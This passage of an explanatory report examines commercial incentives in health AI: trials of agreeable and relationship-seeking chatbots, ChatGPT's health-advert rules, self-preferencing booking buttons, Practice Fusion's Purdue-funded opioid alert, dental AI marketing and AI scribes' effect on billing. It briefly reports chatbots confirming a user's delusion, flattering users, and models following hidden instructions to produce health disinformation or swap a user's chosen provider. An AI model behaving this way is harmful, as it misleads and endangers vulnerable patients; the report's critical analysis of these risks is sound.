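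The chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it both peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version and dropped with the most extreme one, which people found off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking, and that the typical 2025 model was a little below the peak. A company that used ratings from single conversations to adjust its chatbot's warmth would tend to move towards that peak, even if no one intended to make users attached.

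In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal problems every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or using no study chatbot. Those who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but apparently enjoyed it a little less. The researchers had listed the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

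In a separate experiment in the same paper, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one as the style they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging style tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

These two trials support a limited version of the claim about design. Within a month, features that make a chatbot appealing can make people more attached to it and slightly less content with human company, but the trials did not find that such features made anyone ill. They also did not test features that companies add specifically to bring people back, such as unprompted messages and pleas not to leave.

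### People in crisis

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, quotes the company's estimate that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and another 0.15% express suicidal intent.

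| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Among 800 million users | Among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same shares to the more than 900 million users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), although the shares may have changed since. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cautioned that the estimates are rough and the categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some users more than once.

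These are large numbers of people, but the estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused many of these crises or none. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a group of 800 million would include well over two million people with that illness alone, and some of them would mention their symptoms to a chatbot they used every day. OpenAI is best placed to find out whether ChatGPT played a role, because it could compare how often such signs appeared in users who were randomly given the flattering version of GPT-4o in its A/B test and in users who were not.

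The estimates show that OpenAI can detect distress at scale, at least roughly, which weakens any argument that the company could not have known about it. OpenAI published them in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it also said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%.

Some evidence comes from case reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Families have also alleged in court that chatbots contributed to deaths. A detailed record can show how a conversation went wrong, for example when a chatbot repeatedly confirmed a delusion to someone who had begun to doubt it. Doctors often first learn of rare drug reactions from case reports. But case reports can't establish how common the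 harm is, because journalists and lawyers look for the worst cases and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended with the user calling a doctor.

The trials can't rule out these harms either. If signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users in a week, a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would include, on average, one or two such people, and their deterioration wouldn't show in the average results. It is quite possible that chatbots have little effect on most people and a disastrous effect on a few. If so, the existing trials would probably still have produced much the same results.

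### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., NEJM AI, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team developed using therapy dialogues written by experts. Of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, 106 received Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list.

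After four weeks, depression scores among participants with depression had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. At eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. These effects are large, comparable to those of some established treatments. Participants used the chatbot for an average of about six hours and reported a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists.

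A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who know they are waiting may put off other efforts to get better. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in when a response was unsafe, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can't do in the same way. The results apply to Therabot under those conditions and don't justify a companion app that has never measured its users' depression. But they do show that people can get better while talking to a generative chatbot for hours and feeling attached to it.

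There is also evidence in favour of ordinary companion apps, some of it from the lead researcher of the study of manipulative goodbyes. In its 2026 journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports that a session with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In one of the studies, people talked to a companion for about 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after the conversations. One participant told the researchers that it had become "a rather pleasant routine," according to Knowledge at Wharton.

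This does not necessarily conflict with the French trial. De Freitas and colleagues mainly measured relief around each conversation, while Fréget and colleagues measured how people felt after a month. For some people with headaches, painkillers similarly relieve each one but cause more if taken too often. The students who texted a chatbot partly fit this pattern. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that their mood was better after chatting than other students' was after journaling, but they were no less lonely two weeks later. Texting another student reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

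Osmonbekov describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. He mentions no comparison group, so some of them might have felt less lonely without the chatbot. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, said that the chatbot could not replace human relationships, "but it's not nothing."

Professional help is also scarce. The World Health Organization's *Mental Health Atlas* reports a global median of about 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people, and far fewer in poor countries. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, has said that the United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for each available provider. For someone who would otherwise wait six months, a chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still be much better than nothing. The comparison with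 a good therapist matters more for someone who could have seen one but talked to the chatbot instead.

### When engagement is part of treatment

Treatment doesn't work on people who stop it, which complicates objections to companies increasing engagement. In a 2012 review of hundreds of studies, Swift and Greenberg found that about one in five clients dropped out of psychotherapy early. Apps do far worse, with the median app keeping only 3.3% of its users after 30 days, according to *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019). Making such an app warmer, more enjoyable and harder to forget might help patients more than improving its advice. On this view, retention serves the duty to benefit patients, and mental health care has lacked the skills that companies developed to sell subscriptions.

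This is a good argument, so a reminder, a friendly tone or a high retention figure can't by itself show that a company is exploiting people. But the argument justifies engagement only as a means to recovery, and only while the patient needs it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a product is designed for recovery and a planned end to use, as therapists' codes require, or for continued use. An outsider could look for signs of either aim.

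| What to check | Product that aims at recovery | Product that aims at continued use |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Symptoms, sleep, contact with other people | Messages, minutes, return visits |
| When a user improves | It suggests less use, or stopping | It treats the user as it did before |
| When a user stops | It finds out whether they got better | It tries to win them back |
| When use rises sharply | Someone checks whether the user is getting worse | Managers count it as growth |

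Therabot's trial mostly belongs in the middle column because it had a fixed length and measured success by symptoms. Chai's trial belongs in the last column because it measured success by conversation length and retention. Many products will fall between the two. A company can change columns without changing its chatbot, by deciding to release whichever version leaves users healthiest after three months.

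The test needs some adjustment for people whose use has no natural end point. Someone with bipolar disorder may need support for life, and an 85-year-old widower who likes talking to a companion chatbot in the evening has no reason to plan to stop. Doctors regularly review long-term treatment to check whether it still helps. A chatbot could do the same every few months, and suggest cutting back if the user was sleeping less or had stopped seeing friends.

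Companies that advertise chatbots as relief from loneliness or anxiety are offering a health benefit, even if they say they only sell entertainment, and it is reasonable to ask whether they check that users get it. Without such advertising, they could fairly compare themselves to novelists, who aren't expected to plan for their readers' recovery from reading their books.

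## Advertising and referrals in health conversations

The company that runs a chatbot can also earn money from what people do after they read its answer, such as buying a product or booking an appointment. A doctor who owns part of a scanning centre has the same kind of interest in what a patient does next. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. By October 21 it had made them available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

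### How ChatGPT chooses an advert

Adults on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advert below an answer. Suppose one of them asks for low-salt dinner recipes. A meal-kit company has already given OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant, and has set the most it will pay for a view or a click. OpenAI's system compares the hints and the advert with the conversation. If the user has left personalisation on, the system may also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and adverts the user has clicked or hidden.

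The eligible adverts then compete in an auction based on relevance as well as price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also set the system to aim for "conversions", such as purchases or sign-ups, but the people most likely to buy a supplement aren't necessarily the people it would help.

Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions, but not names or conversations. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes code that advertisers put on their websites to report purchases and completed forms to OpenAI. By default, the code also collects details that customers type into forms and sends OpenAI a scrambled version for matching. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed in its privacy policy of April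 30 that it may receive data about users' purchases. OpenAI could therefore learn that someone who asked about hearing loss later booked a hearing test. The clinic could guess the topic of the chat if the person arrived through an advert with hints about hearing loss, though hints don't guarantee where an advert appears.

OpenAI says adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to its user page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, adverts run on separate systems and the chatbot can't see an advert unless the user shares it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate language model reads the chat and nominates adverts. There is little outside evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's claim. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study for the marketing software company SE Ranking, examined 12,974 adverts and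 found the advertiser's site among the answer's sources in only 3.63% of cases. A better test would put the same questions to free accounts with and without adverts. This is possible because OpenAI offers a free option that has no adverts but lower limits.

Separate systems for ads and answers stop an advertiser from buying a more favourable mention in an answer. They wouldn't stop managers from choosing a version of the chatbot that talks more readily about products and so brings in more advertising money. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI does this, and its advertising principles rule out optimising for time spent and put users' trust above revenue. But its handling of GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how a commercial measure can affect a release without anyone intending to harm users.

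### From no health adverts to some

OpenAI set out its advertising rules on health in January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and has changed them several times since. The launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), repeated the original rule, and the changelog in *Ad policies* (2026) records most of the later changes.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's rule |
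|---|---|
| January 16 and February 9 | During the test, no adverts near health or mental health topics |
| April | No default block on medical advice; sensitive conversations still excluded |
| After April 29 | "Personal health conversations" added to the exclusions |
| July | A list of US health categories in which OpenAI may approve advertisers case by case |
| November 20 | More detail on the excluded conversations |

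Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared saved versions of the policy to identify what changed after April 29. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that general questions about exercise or diet might count as non-sensitive.

The policy has separate rules for where adverts may appear and who may buy them. Approved American advertisers can now include health insurers, hospitals, urgent care clinics, dentists, and sellers of supplements, medical tests and consumer medical devices. OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare adverts outside the United States. Prescription drugs are not on the list, though the advertising agency Havas told Marketing Brew it had been "pushing" OpenAI to allow drug brands. *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare* (Horst, 2026) reported on July 16 that some health categories could already apply for review, although OpenAI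 had not yet updated its published policy.

OpenAI's current policy keeps adverts out of conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also excludes conversations involving significant mental distress, grief, loneliness or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including "displacement of human support". These exclusions would protect many of the people whom clinicians worry about most. They also require OpenAI to recognise emotional dependence during a conversation. If OpenAI can do that well enough to withhold an advert, it could use the same signal to suggest a break or encourage the user to call a friend.

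The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked in January whether OpenAI's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. The blanket rule on health lasted less than three months after launch, though OpenAI later restored part of the protection by excluding personal health. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* points out that the launch announcement still contains the original promise, even though OpenAI has updated the page several times. A patient who relied on it would expect more protection than the current policy gives. Apart from a few laws, such as Utah's limits on advertising by mental health chatbots, OpenAI largely decides where health adverts may appear.

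### Three questions about blood pressure

OpenAI says it considers the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. The table shows how the published rules apply to three invented questions.

| Question | February 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "How much does a home blood-pressure monitor cost?" | Probably no advert | Advert seems allowed |
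| "What causes high blood pressure?" | No advert | Advert seems allowed |
| "My blood pressure was 180 this morning" | No advert | Advert seems barred |

The question about the monitor is an ordinary shopping question, and consumer medical devices are an eligible category. The question about causes is medical but reveals nothing about the person asking. OpenAI warns that an educational framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible, so its system would still have to judge whether this one qualifies.

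The message about a reading of 180 is about the user's own health, but it doesn't name an illness. To classify it correctly, the system has to recognise that 180 is very high for the upper blood pressure number. The usual advice is to rest, measure again and contact a doctor promptly if the reading stays that high. Someone who also has chest pain, breathlessness, weakness on one side or trouble speaking needs emergency care.

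If the system misclassified this message as a general wellness question, it might show an advert for a supplement. Even if the answer above it were sound, the advert would give a frightened person an easy alternative to phoning a doctor, and delay is dangerous if the cause is a stroke. An advert for an urgent care clinic might help, although the clinic that won the auction might not be the nearest or accept the user's insurance. If the system made the opposite mistake and withheld an advert from the person comparing monitor prices, that person would lose almost nothing.

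OpenAI loses a possible sale of a few dollars each time it blocks an advert unnecessarily, but may earn money when it places one wrongly. It still has reasons to be careful, since a bad placement could lead to a scandal or a lawsuit, and most advertisers don't want to appear beside a medical emergency. In its policy, OpenAI describes mostly automated reviews with human oversight and acknowledges that no review system is perfect, but gives no error rate.

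Even a perfect classifier would miss people who don't say why they are asking. A man who has just measured 180 might ask only what a better monitor costs. A pharmacist could ask why he wanted one, while ChatGPT might answer the question and show an advert. Or he might describe his reading on Monday and ask for recipes on Tuesday. The placement rule should keep adverts out of Monday's conversation, but OpenAI's guidance for users doesn't make clear whether that conversation could help select Tuesday's advert. He can prevent that use by turning off personalisation.

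### How often adverts appear beside health questions

SE Ranking submitted 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT in the United States on July 23, 2026. Adverts appeared for 28.69% of the healthcare prompts (roughly 700 of about 2,500) and 25.94% of prompts overall. Deda contrasts the healthcare figure with the 2.64% that SE Ranking had found in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

These figures do not show that OpenAI broke its rules. The sample covered commercial queries, not descriptions of symptoms, and SE Ranking didn't publish its prompts. A search for a cheap blood-pressure monitor and a search for a dentist could both count as healthcare. SE Ranking also sells a tool for tracking adverts in ChatGPT, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

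The comparison with Google is even weaker. Search Engine Journal notes that the prompts came from a list built to trigger Google adverts, and that the two sets of data were collected 23 days apart. Google had also only recently begun a small American test of healthcare adverts in AI Mode, according to Horst, so it may have had few to show.

The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. The *ChatGPT Ads Study* by OtterlyAI, another company that tracks AI answers, found adverts on 42.3% of healthcare answers in July. That made healthcare the least ad-heavy industry in its sample, whereas SE Ranking had found it slightly above average. Both studies show that adverts were common beside health-related shopping questions by the summer. To test whether personal health conversations are free of adverts, researchers would need a published set of such conversations, with clinicians deciding in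 advance which ones OpenAI should exclude from advertising.

### The same advice with a different button

A company can also profit from a health answer without selling adverts if it owns the service the user needs next. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, describe two hypothetical chatbots that give the same sound advice to see a clinician. The first gives only that advice. The second also links to its owner's consultation service, carries the conversation into a pre-filled booking form, and leaves the user to search separately for other providers.

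A patient with a changing mole who uses the button for the owner's clinic could be diagnosed later if that clinic's next appointment is in three weeks and a clinic across town has one on Thursday. Both chatbots would get full marks on a test that scored only the wording of their advice. Wójcik and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine the whole product, including its links, defaults and booking forms, and to compare how easily users can reach the owner's service and its competitors.

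A button that books the owner's service can also benefit patients. People often fail to act on a recommendation because booking is tedious, and a clinic that already has someone's records may treat them faster and more safely. Wójcik and colleagues accept this, and would first look for clinical or practical reasons why the owner's service is easier to reach. They would investigate any difference those reasons don't explain, without treating it as proof of bad intent.

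They found no evidence that any health chatbot in use favours its owner's services in this way. One study they cite found that chatbots' answers were less commercially biased than ordinary internet search. Other studies show only that such steering is possible. In one, general-purpose models given hidden instructions produced health disinformation in 88 of 100 responses. In another, outside medicine, models sometimes replaced the provider a user had named with a different one. Some of the authors work for LUX MED, a Polish private healthcare company, so they have practical knowledge of such services and an interest in how regulators treat them.

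### Free tools for doctors

Drug companies can't yet advertise in ChatGPT, but they can reach doctors through specialised AI tools. OpenEvidence, founded in 2022, searches medical journals and answers clinical questions. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of American doctors use it and that investors recently valued it at $15 billion. Its latest models are free to clinicians in the United States, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). Havas told Marketing Brew that its healthcare clients run adverts on OpenEvidence and two other services for doctors, Doximity and DougallGPT. It is less clear how much of OpenEvidence's revenue comes from drug brands.

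A drug advert in an AI tool can appear while a doctor is deciding what to prescribe for a particular patient. Medical journals have carried drug adverts for generations, but doctors see those while leafing through an issue, perhaps weeks before they could matter. Doctors are better placed than patients to judge adverts, and a free tool that helps a rural doctor find the right study could do far more good than its adverts do harm. Adverts are also a milder influence than clinical software that itself steers prescribing, but patients don't see either influence.

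A patient has little way of finding out whether their doctor has seen a drug company's advert. The public record of drug companies' payments to doctors wouldn't list the advert, because showing it to a doctor is not a payment to that doctor.

### Who pays when there are no adverts

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it gives more people access. Answers cost money to produce, many people can't afford a subscription, and adverts let the company offer them better models and more messages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes the finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company's mission is not to benefit only "humanity who can pay". For someone with no doctor nearby, the benefit of a free and reasonably accurate answer about a medicine may far outweigh the annoyance of an advert.

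OpenAI also needs the money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, refers to leaked internal projections of a $14 billion loss in 2026. OpenAI reported that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year as of August 31. Spread over the 1.2 billion people who were using ChatGPT each week by October, that is about 83 cents per person per year. Adverts therefore do not yet pay for much of the free service, which gives the company a strong reason to earn more from them.

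The access argument supports advertising in general more strongly than advertising beside health questions. OpenAI could bring back its February rule and still sell adverts for flights and meal kits, though it would lose some revenue and some users would miss a helpful offer from a clinic or dentist. Adverts beside health questions also expose people on free or low-cost plans to a conflict of interest that subscribers to more expensive plans avoid. People can choose a free option without adverts, but it allows fewer messages, and someone with a complicated illness may need the extra ones.

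Anthropic, by contrast, pledged in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) to keep Claude free of adverts, sponsored links and product placements that users had not requested. The pledge still stands. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's share filing shows no advertising business and no sign of plans for one. Its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and charges for using its models. A large AI company can evidently do without adverts, but this doesn't prove that a free service for more than a billion people could.

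Such a pledge lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in May 2024, and OpenAI announced adverts less than two years later. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that a stock market listing and heavy financial commitments could test Anthropic's position too. A company without adverts also still has other commercial incentives, such as getting people to renew their subscriptions. Anthropic's pledge covers conversations with Claude, so it may not prevent another company from putting adverts in a health app built on Anthropic's models.

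### Whether a label is enough

Commercial influence has long affected doctors who thought they could ignore it. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared meals from drug companies with the prescriptions of about 280,000 American doctors. The study covered four drugs, two of them for high blood pressure, and the meals typically cost less than $20. Doctors who had accepted even one meal prescribed the promoted drug more often than those who had accepted none. Companies may have invited doctors who already liked their products, so the meals may not explain the whole difference.

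Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to correct for it.

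A "sponsored" label on a ChatGPT advert works somewhat differently, because it marks a card separate from the advice. If OpenAI keeps adverts and advice apart, the label is probably enough for a healthy person comparing toothbrushes. It does less for someone who has just had an alarming health reading and sees a product directly below an answer they trust. The label also can't show whether advertising has gradually affected the answer. A chatbot that books appointments at its owner's clinic could disclose the ownership, but patients would gain more if it also made other clinics just as easy to book.

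This is why medicine bans some conflicts of interest instead of only requiring their disclosure. A ban on adverts in all health conversations would also be easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's current policy. Researchers could ask ChatGPT thousands of plainly medical questions and count every advert as a breach. Under the current policy, they first have to decide whether OpenAI should have considered the conversation personal or sensitive, so SE Ranking's 28.69% figure can't show whether the company is following its policy.

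## AI sold to clinics and insurers

Patients who see a "sponsored" label at least know that someone has paid to reach them. When a clinic or insurer buys an AI tool, patients don't see the contract, and the doctor or nurse who uses the tool may not have seen it either. The clinician still has a duty to benefit patients, but someone else chose the tool, and its maker may have tuned it to raise the clinic's income, a drug company's sales or an insurer's savings.

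### Practice Fusion's pain alert

The best-documented case is older than today's AI and involved fairly simple software. Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. It earned money partly from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that doctors saw during patient visits. In 2016 an opioid maker agreed to pay Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. The U.S. Department of Justice later named the maker as Purdue Pharma, which sells OxyContin, in *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty*.

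Practice Fusion admitted the details in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). Purdue worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public alarm about opioids. It wanted to reach patients who had never taken opioids and to switch others from immediate-release to extended-release pills, which were more dangerous but earned Purdue more. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and return 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. One employee told colleagues to leave the estimated return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

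The alert had three steps:

1. It asked the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

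The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and referral to a specialist, but didn't indicate which option suited which patient. Someone who strained their back in March and broke a finger in May could have triggered the alert. The labelling for Purdue's leading drug reserved it for pain that needed daily, round-the-clock treatment and that other treatments couldn't control. In March 2016, new federal guidelines also recommended that doctors prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert and left these recommendations out.

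Doctors had little chance of noticing the conflict of interest. The alert looked like a clinical reminder rather than an advert. Asking about pain is good practice, most of the options on the menu were sensible, and no brand name appeared. Even the contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of Purdue's products. Doctors could not have known that Purdue's marketing staff had asked for the extended-release option. The two companies had also discussed using the software to screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, which might have protected some of them, but dropped the idea.

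The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This difference doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because the alert appeared for patients in pain, who were more likely to get opioids anyway. Laine and Doctor (2020) report that the alert led doctors to start more than 700,000 pain care plans between 2016 and 2017, and that 20% to 33% of these involved opioids. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release opioids and that patients on these drugs were the least likely to report that their pain had eased. These patients may have been in worse pain to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

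Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. More than $26 million of this was criminal fines and forfeiture under the federal anti-kickback law. The civil part also covered 13 other sponsored alerts, about which the company made no admissions. The agreement required an independent body to approve any future sponsored alerts. According to the department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), prosecutors later alleged that the company had failed to replace this body after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid a further $200,000.

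### How companies sell AI to dentists

Unlike Practice Fusion, which hid its sales figures from doctors, some makers of dental AI advertise theirs. Their programs mark possible decay or bone loss in colour on X-rays, and the dentist can show the marked image to the patient.

*Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Moezzi and Hofmann, 2026) studied marketing by four such companies in September and October 2025. Pearl promised "Guaranteed ROI" (return on investment) and claimed that its product raised patients' acceptance of proposed treatment by 37% for deep cleaning, 34% for crowns and 19% for fillings. It also advertised that the images made it "harder for patients to question" a treatment plan. Overjet claimed 25% higher acceptance and an average return of 18 times the cost. VideaHealth offered to "unlock hidden revenue" in a practice's existing X-rays.

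Higher treatment acceptance can be good for patients, because a clear picture may persuade people who put off treatment they need when a tooth doesn't hurt yet. But the advertised figures count all accepted treatments, whether or not patients needed them. A program may mark a faint spot in the enamel that fluoride and a check in six months would have dealt with. If the dentist suggests a filling, the patient sees a red patch on a screen and agrees. The dentist earns more, and the patient permanently loses part of a tooth. This can happen without anyone lying, and the dentist may trust the red patch as much as the patient does.

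Moezzi and Hofmann examined advertising, not treatment, so their study doesn't show that any patient had an unnecessary filling. They deliberately chose material on subjects such as revenue, patient communication and clinical decisions, and left out purely technical pages. The companies also claimed clinical benefits, such as catching problems earlier, but none of the material covered the harms of unnecessary treatment.

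Evidence on dentists' decisions is limited. In *Artificial intelligence for caries detection* (2021), Mertens and colleagues randomly gave 22 dentists AI support on some X-rays but not others. With the AI, the dentists found more early decay but also chose invasive treatment more often. The trial used another company's software, and the dentists judged images rather than treating patients. A better trial would follow patients for a few years and have independent dentists judge whether each treatment was needed, without knowing which practices used AI.

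### Fuller notes or bigger bills

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the note, so the doctor can look at the patient instead of typing. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (Estiri, 2026), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, cites studies covering more than 2.5 million uses, in which scribes saved doctors about 20 minutes a day and reduced burnout.

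The note also determines the bill. American doctors bill visits at different levels, and a longer or more complex visit pays more. Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways a scribe can raise a doctor's income. A fuller note may justify a higher billing level, the software may suggest billing codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved may allow more visits.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who didn't. American payers measure doctors' work in relative value units (RVUs). Adopters billed 1.81 more of these a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. An editorial quoted in *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* (Becker's Physician Leadership) puts the rise at 5.8%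 more units and 2.8% more visits, so roughly half of the gain seems to have come from billing more per visit. Doctors chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The gain in billing is about $254 a month. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports that scribes cost from $99 to more than $600 per doctor per month, so this gain wouldn't cover the subscription at the higher prices. A vendor that charges $600 therefore has a reason to help its customers bill more. Hannah Neprash, a researcher interviewed by NIHCM, said that many vendors claim to enable higher-intensity billing through more complete notes. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system earned much more, an extra $1,004 per provider per month.

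The new bills may simply be more accurate. A doctor who adjusts a patient's diabetes medicine and then spends ten minutes on her depression may forget to document the depression. Trilliant Health, an analytics company, found a rise in high-intensity billing codes at six health systems that had adopted scribes. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that the rise probably means doctors used to bill too little, perhaps because of incomplete notes or fear of fraud charges.

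Insurers suspect that AI is inflating hospital bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers, attributes an estimated $942 million in extra costs between 2023 and 2025 to a rise in complex diagnoses, and says hospitals' AI coding tools contributed. These tools, which are not necessarily scribes, search records for billable conditions. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of the extra cost came from secondary diagnoses, which can be based on a single laboratory value. For example, a low blood count after bowel surgery can be coded as anaemia, which moves the claim into a higher-paying category. The association found no evidence of a matching change in patients' care.

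The insurers' association has an obvious interest in the finding because its members pay these bills. The American Hospital Association, whose members receive the money, replied that the analysis lacked context. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies that make billing tools blame the billing system. They have a point, since paying more for longer records will tend to encourage them.

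Both explanations are probably true of some bills. Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in the share of claims that insurers refused, but this is weak evidence that the bills were accurate, because an inflated claim with a thorough note would probably get through. They say they can't distinguish more care or better coding from inflated billing. Since a scribe starts from a recording, auditors could compare a sample of recordings with the bills, without knowing which doctors' notes the AI had written. Inflated bills raise patients' premiums and charges, and a recorded diagnosis that nobody made could mislead the next doctor.

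### WISeR and payment from savings

Insurers and governments also buy AI, usually to spend less. On January 1, 2026, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. In each state, a private company uses AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them. The treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Traditional Medicare had seldom required prior approval.

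The company receives a share of the spending its refusals prevent. The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the parts of the formula but gives no percentages, so the percentages in this example are invented.

| Step | Invented figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average regional cost of the treatment | | $5,000 |
| Medicare's discount | 10% off | $4,500 |
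| The company's share | 20% | $900 |
| Adjustment for accuracy and speed | × 0.95 | $855 |

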